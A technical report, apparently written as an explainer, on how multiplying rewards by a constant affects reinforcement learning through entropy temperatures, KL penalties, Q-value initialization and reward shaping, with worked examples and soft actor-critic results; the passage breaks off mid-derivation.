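# How the size of rewards affects reinforcement learning through entropy bonuses, KL penalties and step sizes

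## Rewards, policies and the units in which rewards are measured

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the program receives after each action, and its size is mostly up to whoever sets up the task. A win in a game can add 1 or 100, and a robot's fall can subtract 0.1 or 10. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which behaviour earns the most, but it can change what the program learns to do, or even prevent learning altogether, because the training procedure weighs rewards against other quantities that do not scale with them.

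### The agent, its policy and its return

The program is usually called the agent, and everything outside it is called the environment. At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a next state, often partly by chance. The policy is the agent's rule for picking actions, and it gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action in every state.

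An agent that went only for the next reward would often do badly. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that provides wireless coverage to users on the ground. Hovering over a crowd pays well now, but the battery is low, and a trip to the charging station may pay more in the long run. The target is therefore the return, the sum of all the rewards along the way, in which later rewards usually count for less:

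G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, rewards of 2, 0 and 5 give a return of 2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.25. An endless series of rewards of 1 has a return of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so small rewards can add up to large returns. In tasks with a fixed number of steps, people also use the undiscounted sum of rewards as the return. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field, notes that algorithms often optimize the undiscounted sum but estimate values with a discount.

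Both the environment and the policy involve chance, so a policy is measured by its average return, called the expected return J(π). A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The value of the state, V(s), is the average of the Q-values weighted by the policy's action probabilities. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average. The agent has to estimate these quantities from experience. Most methods do this using the Bellman equation, in which the Q-value equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states.

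*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), a theoretical study of agents that seek entropy as well as reward, uses a one-step task with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 2 and action 2 gives a reward of 1. Because the task has only one step, each action's Q-value equals its reward. A policy that takes action 1 with probability 0.75 has a value of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75. The advantage is 2 − 1.75 = 0.25 for action 1 and 1 − 1.75 = −0.75 for action 2. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, the advantages average to zero, as they always do.

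### Scale and offset

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c changes the reward scale. Adding a constant b to every reward gives it an offset. People sometimes speak of both as making rewards bigger, but they do different things to the two-action task:

| | Original rewards | Scale, c = 10 | Offset, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-values of the two actions | 2 and 1 | 20 and 10 | 12 and 11 |
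| Gap between them | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Value of the three-to-one policy | 1.75 | 17.5 | 11.75 |
| Advantages | 0.25 and −0.75 | 2.5 and −7.5 | 0.25 and −0.75 |

The scale multiplies the gap between the two actions' Q-values, and therefore their advantages. The offset raises both Q-values by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged, but it can have a large effect on values. In an endless task with γ = 0.9, an offset of 10 raises the value of every state by 100. This report is about the scale, and the offset matters only where the two are easy to confuse.

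Changing the scale of rewards means multiplying every reward by the same factor. Bista's drone receives a weighted sum of four terms, one for quality of service and three penalties for energy use, collisions and broken constraints. Doubling all four weights changes only the scale, but doubling just the energy weight penalizes energy use more heavily relative to service, which creates a different task that may have a different best policy.

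That a true change of scale cannot alter which policy has the highest expected return takes two lines to show:

J_c(π) = E[c r₀ + γ c r₁ + γ² c r₂ + …] = c · J(π)

J(π₁) > J(π₂) exactly when c · J(π₁) > c · J(π₂), because c is positive

Multiplying all rewards by a constant c preserves the whole ranking of policies, whatever the environment or discount factor. The constant must be positive, because c = −1 would reverse the ranking and c = 0 would make every policy equally good.

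The appendix of *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* extends the argument to offsets, for tasks with a fixed number of steps T. Adding b to the reward at every step then gives every policy the same extra total, b · T, so the offset cannot favour any of them. If the agent's actions decide when the task ends, a positive offset encourages it to prolong the task and a negative one encourages it to finish early, so the best policy can change. Scaling does not require a fixed number of steps. The formal theorems on reward changes that preserve the best policy cover much more than scaling and offsets.

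### Entropy and KL divergence

The two-line argument covers an agent that pursues expected return and nothing else. Many training methods give the agent a second aim, which they express through the probabilities in its policy. One such aim is entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices in a state:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

With two actions, a policy that chooses each with equal probability has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.693. A policy that favors one action three to one has an entropy of 0.562, one that takes the same action 99 times in 100 has 0.056, and a deterministic policy has 0. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, uses the general bound that entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, which is 2.303 for ten actions. This bound is the same whether the rewards are in the thousandths or the thousands.

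The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the policy with a reference policy π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. If the reference takes action 1 with probability 0.9 and the agent takes it with probability 0.75, the divergence is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.9) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.1), or about 0.092. Swapping the two policies gives 0.072, so the order matters. If the reference instead takes each action half the time, the agent's divergence is 0.131, which is the reference's entropy of 0.693 minus the agent's entropy of 0.562. *Will it Blend?* (2018) points out that, in general, a penalty for leaving a uniformly random policy equals an entropy bonus up to an added constant.

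Both quantities are given in nats, which means they are computed with the natural logarithm. Logarithms to base 2 give bits, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. *A genuinely natural information measure* (2021) argues that entropy is "by definition, a unitless quantity" and that the words "bits" and "nats" only record which calculation produced the number. The discussion below doesn't depend on whether nats are units, because entropy isn't measured in units of reward either way.

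### Reward as a quantity with a unit

A reward is measured in some unit. *Combining AI Control Systems and Human Decision Support via Robustness and Criticality* (2024), which studies game-playing agents among others, deliberately keeps rewards in the environment's own scale, such as the points of a game, so that human users can interpret them. Even when the number stands for nothing in particular, it helps to give it a unit, the reward unit, as physicists do for length.

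Returns, Q-values, state values and advantages then all carry the reward unit, because they are sums and averages of rewards. Probabilities, the discount factor, entropy and KL divergence do not carry it. Adding an entropy to a return is therefore like adding a pure number to a length, and it makes sense only with a coefficient in between:

expected return + α · H

The coefficient α, the temperature, must carry the reward unit. If rewards are in points, α is in points per nat. (In a task of many steps each step earns its own entropy bonus, and the same reasoning holds.)

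Multiplying all rewards by c now looks like a change from metres to centimetres. Anyone who makes that change has to convert α too. Whoever leaves α at its old number has changed the problem, and a line of algebra gives the amount. Writing R for the expected return,

c · R + α · H = c · (R + (α/c) · H)

so rewards that are c times as large, with the old α, pose the same problem as the old rewards with α divided by c. The same holds for a KL penalty, where the second term has a minus sign and a KL coefficient, β, in place of α.

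In the two-action task, multiplying the rewards by 10 without changing α reverses the ranking of the policies. With the original rewards and α = 1, always choosing action 1 scores 2 + 0 = 2, and the three-to-one policy scores higher, at 1.75 + 0.562 = 2.31. With the rewards multiplied by 10 and α still at 1, the scores are 20 and 18.06, so the deterministic policy scores higher. Raising α to 10 as well changes the scores to 20 and 23.1, which restores the original ranking. Adding 10 to each of the original rewards with α = 1 gives 12 and 12.31, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

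Research on decision-makers with limited capacity to process information has long treated the coefficient as an exchange rate between units of information and units of utility, as in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015). Physical temperature, from which α takes its name, can be interpreted similarly. Bédard, Berthelette and colleagues (2024) argue in *Temperature as Joules per Bit* that the temperature of a system in equilibrium is the energy needed to increase its information capacity by one bit. If we replace energy with reward and bits with nats, α is the amount of reward that one more nat of entropy is worth.

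An entropy coefficient α chosen for rewards of a few points has little effect when rewards are in the thousands. *DIME* (2025), which presents a reinforcement learning method with diffusion models as policies, notes that the choice of α depends on the range of the rewards and the dimensionality of the action space, so α must be tuned for each environment.

Units also help with notation, which varies between papers. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), α is a temperature, and only utility maximisation remains as it shrinks to zero. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* uses α for the inverse temperature, which multiplies the utility. *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (2026) uses α for the temperature and β for its inverse. The term a coefficient multiplies shows which of the two it is. A coefficient on the entropy or the KL divergence is in reward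 units per nat, and one on the reward is in nats per reward unit. From here on, α is always the temperature and β the KL coefficient, both in reward units per nat.

Some settings need no conversion. In ε-greedy exploration, a common way to make an agent try new things, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated Q-value. The probability ε has no unit, and multiplying all the estimates by c doesn't change which one is highest, so the rule works the same on either scale as long as the estimates scale with the rewards. Checking units identifies the coefficients that should be converted, but calculation and experiment are needed to find out how much harm an unconverted one does.

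Reward size matters in four places, where rewards interact with quantities that are not measured in the same unit. An entropy bonus adds α times the policy's entropy to the reward, so α sets how much reward one unit of entropy is worth. A KL penalty, as in the training of language models from human feedback, subtracts β times the model's divergence from a reference model, so β sets how much reward one unit of divergence cancels. The learning rate η converts gradients in reward units into changes to the policy's parameters, which have no reward unit, so η must be in inverse reward units. Neural networks that estimate returns start from weights of a fixed size but must produce estimates as large as the returns, so rescaling the rewards changes the values they have to fit and the errors they make.

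## Changes of reward that preserve the best policy, and changes that preserve learning

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number keeps the best policy at the top of the ranking, but training involves more than that ranking. An agent with an entropy bonus aims for a policy that maximises something other than return, and every agent reaches its target through many estimates and trials. Two reward functions can therefore be equivalent in three ways:

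- They have the same optimal policies.
- They have the same soft-optimal policy, which maximises reward plus α times entropy, at the same temperature α.
- They produce the same learning dynamics, so that the agent makes the same choices in the same order throughout training.

Each requirement in the list is stricter than the one before it, provided the comparison keeps to one algorithm. A change of reward that preserves the soft-optimal policy also preserves the optimal policies, but not vice versa. Two runs that match at every step end with the same policy, though runs can also reach the same policy after learning very differently. The proviso is needed because an agent without an entropy bonus doesn't learn toward the soft-optimal policy, so it can learn identically from rewards whose soft-optimal policies differ.

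The table compares five changes of reward. The last column is for Q-learning with all estimates starting at zero and ε-greedy exploration. "No" means that the change generally makes a difference, though not in every task.

| Change to the rewards | Same optimal policies | Same soft-optimal policy, α fixed | Same choices in Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by c > 0 | yes | no | yes |
| Add a constant, task never ends | yes | yes | no |
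| Add a constant, agent can end the task | no | no | no |
| Potential-based shaping | yes | yes | no |
| Redistribution over next states | yes | yes | no |

### Extra rewards that cancel along the way

Designers often add small rewards to guide an agent, for example for moving closer to a goal. This is called reward shaping, and it goes wrong when the agent can collect the extras without ever reaching the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns an additional

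F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Summed along a path of n steps with the usual discounting, these terms cancel in pairs:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In an endless task the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, so shaping changes every return from a given starting state by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). If the task can end, the potential of the end state has to be zero, or γⁿΦ(sₙ) would remain in the return and depend on when the agent reached that state.

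Suppose a corridor has three cells (start, middle and goal), with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and γ = 0.9. Walking straight to the goal returns 0.9, while going to the middle, back to the start and then to the goal returns 0.729. Shaping with potentials of 0.5, 0.8 and 0 for the three cells lowers both returns by 0.5, the potential of the start, to 0.4 and 0.229. The direct path still returns 0.171 more.

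In this example, the step from start to middle earns a bonus of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, and the step back incurs a penalty of 0.35. If a designer includes the bonus but leaves out the penalty, moving back and forth between the two cells forever returns 0.22/(1 − 0.81) = 1.158, while walking straight to the goal returns 0.22 + 0.9 = 1.12, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

Conversely, Ng and colleagues also proved that any reward change other than potential-based shaping or a positive linear transformation can make the resulting policy suboptimal for the original task, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

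### Every change that keeps the optimal policies

With a fixed environment, many more changes are safe. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all of them. They study reward learning, where a program infers rewards from behaviour, so they need to know which reward functions the behaviour cannot tell apart. They prove that two reward functions R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies exactly when there is a function Ψ over states such that, averaging over next states,

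E[R₂(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. Ψ is the value of each state under the best policy for R₂. The optimal actions have to achieve that value, and all other actions have to fall short of it, by any amount.

Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant c meets this condition. If V* and Q* are the optimal values for the old rewards, choosing Ψ = cV* makes the left side cQ*(s,a), which equals cV*(s) for optimal actions and is smaller for all others.

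The condition also permits very uneven changes. In the one-step task with rewards of 2 and 1 from the previous section, action 1 stays optimal if the 1 becomes 1.999 or −1,000. But these changes are guaranteed to preserve the best policy only in that environment. If action 1 failed one time in ten and then gave no reward, it would earn 1.8 on average, which is more than 1 but less than 1.999. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) states that shaping a reward function and multiplying it by a positive number preserve the optimal policies whatever the environment's transitions.

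A change of reward can keep the individual rewards in the same order and still change the best policy. For example, if one path earns 2 and then 2, and another earns 3 and then 0, their returns at γ = 0.9 are 3.8 and 3. Squaring each reward preserves the order of 0, 2 and 3, but the returns become 7.6 and 9, so the second path is now better. Scaling preserves the best policy because it multiplies whole returns by c, whereas squaring gives large rewards extra weight.

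### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a constant b to every reward in an endless task is a case of potential-based shaping. If every state has the same potential k, each step earns an extra γk − k = −(1 − γ)k. This equals b when

k = −b/(1 − γ)

With b = 10 and γ = 0.9, the potential is −100. Shaping subtracts each state's potential from its value, so every value rises by 100, as in the previous section.

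The argument fails if the task can end, because the end state must have potential zero. Shaping then adds b on ordinary steps, but on the final step it adds −k = b/(1 − γ), the discounted total of receiving b forever. A plain offset adds only b on the final step, so the agent loses all the later b's by finishing.

Suppose an agent can finish for a reward of 1, which ends the task, or wait for a reward of 0 and face the same choice again. At γ = 0.9, finishing at once is best. Adding 1 to every reward makes finishing worth 2 and waiting forever worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so never finishing is best. Any offset above 1/9 has this effect. Adding 10 to the final reward, and 1 to the others, makes finishing worth 11, which is again better than waiting forever by 1.

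### The same soft-optimal policy

An agent with an entropy bonus has a single best policy, the soft-optimal policy, which gives every action some probability:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q_soft(s,a)/α)

Q_soft is a Q-value that counts future entropy bonuses along with future rewards. For a fixed α, Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions have the same soft-optimal policy exactly when potential-based shaping, redistribution over next states, or a combination of the two turns one into the other. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 2 can replace a reward of 1 for both.

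The key step in the proof is that adding the same amount to all the Q-values in a state multiplies every exponential in the policy formula by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. No other change to the Q-values preserves the probabilities. Shaping lowers every soft Q-value in a state by Φ(s), so it preserves the soft-optimal policy. Redistribution also preserves it, because it doesn't change the Q-values. Scaling changes the gaps between the Q-values, so it generally changes the policy. The exception is a task in which all actions are equally good in every state, where the soft-optimal policy is uniformly random at every scale.

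In the one-step task with rewards of 2 and 1 and α = 1, the soft-optimal policy takes action 1 with probability 0.731. Multiplying the rewards by 0.1 changes this probability to 0.525, and multiplying them by 10 changes it to 0.99995. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves it at 0.731. Gleave and Toyer note that scaling rewards up tends to make the soft-optimal policy less random, and scaling them down tends to make it more random. They also note that scaling the rewards multiplies the soft advantages (the soft Q-values minus the soft value of the state) by the same factor only approximately. In this example the soft advantages are −0.313 and −1.313, and at ten times the reward they are about −0.00005 and −10.00005, so only the gap between them grows exactly tenfold.

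This means an observer can read the reward scale off a soft-optimal policy but not off an optimal one. Someone who sees probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, and knows that α is 1, can calculate that the rewards differ by ln(0.731/0.269) = 1. Seeing that an optimal policy always takes action 1 shows only that action 1 is better. Without knowing α, the observer can recover the gap only as a multiple of α, because a gap of 10 at α = 10 gives the same probabilities. (People's noisy choices between pairs of behaviours can also carry information about scale.)

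*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) proves that shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged for agents with a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy, if the penalty coefficient is fixed. The paper also claims that no other change does so, relying on a 2021 result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that this result is for rewards that depend on the state and action but not on the next state, which leave nothing to redistribute. When rewards can depend on the next state, redistribution also leaves the best policy unchanged, so the claim is slightly too strong. In both cases, scaling is not among the changes that preserve the best policy.

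### Q-learning from a table of zeros

Q-learning keeps a table with one estimated Q-value for every combination of state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving r and arriving in s′, the agent updates one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η (r + γ max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a))

The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate, and the step size η, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error the agent corrects.

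Now run two agents in the same environment, one with rewards r and the other with rewards c · r. Both tables start at zero, so at the start every entry in the scaled agent's table is c times the corresponding entry in the other table (c · 0 = 0). Suppose this is still true at some later step, and both agents have the same experience. The scaled agent's new entry is

cQ(s,a) + η (c r + γ max cQ(s′,·) − cQ(s,a)) = c [Q(s,a) + η (r + γ max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a))]

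which is c times the other agent's new entry. The step uses the fact that the largest of several numbers multiplied by a positive c is c times the largest of them.

The agents also choose the same actions. Greedy agents, which always take the action with the highest estimate, do so at any scale if they break ties in the same way, and ε-greedy agents do so if they also use the same random numbers. The agents therefore have the same next experience, and by induction they behave identically throughout training, with one table always c times the other. This holds even if η changes during training, as long as both agents follow the same schedule.

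The error and the table entry are both in reward units, so the step size η has no unit and needs no conversion here. Most other learning algorithms do require a conversion.

### When the starting values do not scale

The proof requires the scaled agent's initial values to be c times the other agent's. Initial values of zero meet this condition for every c, but nonzero ones must be multiplied by c along with the rewards, just as a temperature must.

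Suppose that both entries in the table for the one-step task start at 0.5, that η = 0.1, and that a greedy agent tries action 2 first, which gives a reward of 1. The estimate for action 2 rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. This is higher than the 0.5 for action 1, so the agent keeps choosing action 2 as its estimate rises towards 1, and never tries action 1, which gives a reward of 2.

If the rewards are multiplied by 0.1, to 0.2 and 0.1, but the starting values stay at 0.5, the estimate for action 2 falls to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.5) = 0.46. The agent then switches to action 1, whose estimate falls to 0.47. Both estimates keep falling as the agent switches between the actions. The estimate for action 1 never falls below 0.2, while the estimate for action 2 falls to 0.19 after 14 tries of that action. From then on the agent always takes action 1, so the smaller rewards lead it to the better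 action.

With random exploration, the agent eventually finds the better action whatever the scale of the rewards, but the scale still affects how long this takes. With ε = 0.1, the agent with the original rewards takes action 1 by chance about once every 20 steps. Once its estimate for action 2 is close to 1, it needs four such tries before its estimate for action 1 is higher, which takes 80 steps on average.

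A starting value of 0.5 is pessimistic when the actions give rewards of 1 and 2, and optimistic when they give 0.1 and 0.2. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, reviews earlier results on tasks where the agent has to find a goal. The time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are below the true ones, but grows only polynomially if they are optimistic and the environment is deterministic. Multiplying the rewards by a constant while keeping the same nonzero starting values can move an agent from one case to the other.

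Some exploration rules also break the equivalence, even when the table starts at zero. Softmax exploration takes actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α). Suppose a task has two actions, α = 1 and η = 0.1, and the agent's first action earns a reward of 1, which raises its estimate to 0.1. The agent then repeats that action with probability 0.525. Multiplying the rewards by 10 raises this probability to 0.731, and multiplying them by 100 raises it to 0.99995. Q-learning still estimates the values of the greedy policy in each case, but the agent with large rewards collects very different data and may take far longer to try the other action.

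### Shaping as a change of starting values

Shaping also keeps the best policy but changes learning. Wiewiora showed how by comparing two Q-learning agents. One starts with a table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards with potential Φ. The other starts with Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping rewards. If the two have the same experiences, their tables change by the same amount at every step.

To see why, write each entry as its starting value plus its total change so far, Δ. The shaped agent's error is

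r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max[Q₀(s′,·) + Δ(s′,·)] − Q₀(s,a) − Δ(s,a)

The other agent has no shaping reward, but its table contains the potentials, so its error is

r + γ max[Q₀(s′,·) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′,·)] − Q₀(s,a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s,a)

Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, so it can be moved outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. In the corridor, for example, the step from the middle to the goal has a reward of 1 and a shaping reward of −0.8. An agent that uses shaping and starts with a table of zeros has an error of 0.2. An agent without shaping whose table starts at 0.8 in the middle cell also has an error of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

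The tables differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Wiewiora therefore requires the agents to choose actions using only the differences between Q-values. Greedy, ε-greedy and softmax exploration all do this, so the two agents also make the same choices if they use the same random numbers.

The equivalence requires different starting values in the table, so adding shaping without changing them generally changes learning. For example, adding a constant b to every reward in a task that never ends is shaping with a potential of −b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and b = 1, an agent whose values start at zero learns as if there were no offset and its values had started at −10. With b = −1, it learns as if they had started at +10. The constant doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make the same starting values very pessimistic or very optimistic.

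In experiments by Adamczyk and colleagues, shaping sped up learning in agents with a KL penalty, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. Faster learning is usually the reason to use shaping in practice.

Redistributing reward over next states also changes learning. If the value table starts at zero and η = 0.1, an action that always gives a reward of 1 has an estimate of 0.1 after one try. If the reward is instead 0 or 2 with equal probability, the estimate is 0 or 0.2. The average estimate is still 0.1, but a greedy agent that gets a 0 first may choose differently from then on.

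Wiewiora's equivalence holds for Q-learning and related algorithms such as Sarsa, but it assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action. A continuous state space has no such table. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still help there, since the potential can be any function of the state, including one that the agent's own estimates could not represent. Neural networks have the same difficulty, because their starting outputs depend on their initial weights. The equivalence also requires that adding the same constant to every Q-value leaves the action choices unchanged. An agent that picks actions in proportion to their Q-values violates this requirement. With Q-values of 2 and 1, it takes the better action two times in three, but adding 10 to both lowers this to 12/23, or 52%. Multiplying them by 10 leaves it at two in three, so this rule responds to offsets and ignores scale,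 the reverse of softmax exploration.

### Rewards that change during training

All of these results assume that the change of reward stays the same throughout training. Shaping needs this assumption for its terms to cancel. If the potential changes from Φ to Φ′ after the first step, the return gains an extra γ(Φ(s₁) − Φ′(s₁)), which depends on where the agent went, so it can favour some actions over others. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee covers only fixed potentials, whereas many current methods revise their shaping rewards during training.

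The Q-learning proof needs a fixed c for a similar reason. If the rewards become ten times as large halfway through training, every entry in the table is a tenth of the size it should be. The rest of the run is like a new run at the larger scale with poorly chosen starting values. An agent that stores past experiences and learns from them again, as many do, would also mix rewards from both scales. Normalisation can cause this change of scale when it divides rewards by a running estimate of their size, because c changes with the estimate. Bahrpeyma lists stored experience and reward normalisation among the features of modern systems that mean the guarantees should be checked again, and treats as unresolved the relationship between how fast rewards adapt and how stable learning remains.

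## Reward size against the temperature of an entropy bonus

Of the changes of reward compared above, only scaling keeps the optimal policies and still moves the soft-optimal one. An agent with an entropy bonus maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

where the sum runs over all steps t. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review, gives this as the objective of maximum entropy reinforcement learning, the usual name for such methods.

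### The soft Bellman equation

The soft Q-value follows the same Bellman equation as the ordinary one, except that the value V of a state now includes entropy:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = the largest value, over all policies, of Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + α H(π(·|s))

*Mind Your Entropy* (2025) points out that the soft Q-value counts rewards from the current step but entropy only from the next step on. The agent accounts for the policy's entropy at the current state when it chooses its policy there. That entropy is the same whichever action the agent then draws, so leaving it out of Q doesn't affect the comparison between actions.

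The maximisation has an exact solution. Let Z be the sum of exp(Q(s,a)/α) over all actions, and let p(a) = exp(Q(s,a)/α)/Z. Writing out the KL divergence between any policy π and p gives

Σ π(a) Q(s,a) + α H(π) = α ln Z − α KL(π‖p)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals p. The best policy is therefore p, the softmax formula from the previous section, and the value of the state is α ln Z. Substituting this into the first equation gives the soft Bellman equation, which Hu, Abbeel and Fox (2021), in *Count-Based Temperature Scheduling for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, write in the same form:

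Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ α ln Σ exp(Q(s′,a′)/α) ]

The expression α ln Σ exp(Q/α) is a softened maximum. For Q-values of 1 and 0 it gives 1.313 at α = 1, of which 0.731 is expected reward and 0.582 is the entropy bonus. At α = 0.1 it gives 1.000005, almost exactly the ordinary maximum. At α = 10 it gives 7.44, nearly all of it from the entropy bonus.

### The scaling identity

Suppose Q solves the soft Bellman equation for rewards r and temperature α. Multiply both by the same positive c and try cQ as the solution. The value of each state becomes

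cα ln Σ exp(cQ(s,a)/(cα)) = cα ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α) = cV(s)

because c cancels inside the exponential. The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation is then

c r(s,a) + γ E[cV(s′)] = c ( r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] ) = cQ(s,a)

so cQ is a solution. With γ below 1 the equation has only one, so cQ must be the soft Q-value of the new problem. The policy is proportional to exp(cQ/(cα)), which equals exp(Q/α), so it hasn't changed at all.

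Only the ratio of the rewards to the temperature therefore matters. Liu, Gu and Liu (2020) similarly write in *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* that the ratio of temperature to reward scale determines how much the agent explores.

The identity also holds during learning when the table starts at zero. Softmax exploration makes Q-learning sensitive to reward scale, as the previous section showed. But if α grows by the same factor as the rewards, so do all the table entries and state values. The action probabilities then stay the same, and the two agents again make the same choices throughout.

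### Two actions at three scales

Take a one-step task in which action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives 0, with α = 1. The better action has probability

1 / (1 + exp(−c · 1/α))

when someone multiplies the rewards by c. The probabilities match those of the earlier task with rewards of 2 and 1, since only the gap between the rewards counts.

| Reward scale c | Probability of the better action | Entropy in nats | Average number of choices per try of the worse action |
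|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.692 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | about 22,000 |

At c = 0.1, the agent gives up 47.5% of the reward it could earn, and its entropy is almost 0.693 nats, the entropy of a fair coin flip. At c = 10, it gives up almost nothing. The agent takes the better action 90% of the time when the reward gap is 2.2α, and 99% of the time when the gap is 4.6α.

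The large scale looks better in every respect if the agent already knows the Q-values, but an agent that is still learning may rank the actions wrongly. If it estimates the worse action's Q-value to be 10α higher than the better one's, it tries the better action about once in 22,000 choices, so it can take a very long time to correct the mistake.

### Reward scales in soft actor-critic

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) leaves the temperature α out of its equations, since dividing the rewards by α has the same effect. Its algorithm, SAC, trains two kinds of neural network on stored experience. The critic estimates soft Q-values, and the actor outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution over actions, which training pushes towards the softmax policy. Without a separate α, the size of the rewards alone sets how random the actor should be.

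"Soft Actor-Critic: Off-Policy Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Stochastic Actor" tests SAC with different reward scales on Ant-v1, where a simulated four-legged robot has to move forward. With small rewards, the policy became nearly uniform and failed to exploit the rewards, so it performed much worse. With large rewards, the policy improved quickly at first, but then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in poor solutions for lack of exploration. With an intermediate scale, it learned faster and reached a better final result.

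The agent fails for different reasons at small and large reward scales. When the scale is small, the soft-optimal policy itself is bad at the task, so an agent that learned it perfectly would still walk badly. When the scale is large, the soft-optimal policy is close to the one with the highest return, but the agent collects too narrow a range of experience to find it.

The Ant-v1 results don't isolate the effect of temperature, however, because raising the reward scale also makes the critic's targets larger, which can affect a neural network even when the ratio of reward to α stays the same. Multiplying the rewards by 5 with α = 1 gives the same soft-optimal policy as leaving them unchanged with α = 0.2, but the critic has to output numbers five times as large. The softmax formula predicts the nearly uniform policy seen at small reward scales, so temperature probably explains most of that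 failure. It is harder to tell how much the larger targets contribute to the effect at large scales.

Haarnoja and colleagues tuned the reward scale by hand for each task. The last column gives the equivalent temperature in the task's original reward units.

| Simulated robot | Action dimensions | Reward scale | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-v1 | 3 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Walker2d-v1 | 6 | 5 | 0.2 |
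| HalfCheetah-v1 | 6 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Ant-v1 | 8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Humanoid-v1 | 17 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Humanoid (rllab) | 21 | 10 | 0.1 |

The reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning. The learning rate, discount factor and network sizes stayed the same for all six robots. The two humanoids, which come from different software packages, needed scales that differ by a factor of two, so the number of joints doesn't by itself determine the right value.

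The published scores also don't show the temperature's full effect, because Haarnoja and colleagues replaced the random policy with its mean action at test time. The mean action generally earned more, so a policy with too high a temperature can score higher in testing than in training, although its mean action may not be the one that maximizes return.

Later versions of SAC adjust the temperature automatically during training.

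### Entropy as a reward for every step

The agent earns an entropy bonus at every step, so the bonuses add up. An agent that forever chooses between two actions with equal probability earns 0.693α per step, for a discounted total of 69.3α at γ = 0.99. In an endless task where every state offers the same bonus, the bonus acts like a constant offset and doesn't change the best policy. When the agent can end the task, the entropy bonus can change the best policy, because even a constant offset does.

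For the previous section's agent, which can finish for a reward of 1 or wait for 0 at γ = 0.9, finishing at once gives the highest return. With an entropy bonus and α = 1, the soft Bellman equation for this task is

V = ln( exp(1) + exp(0.9V) )

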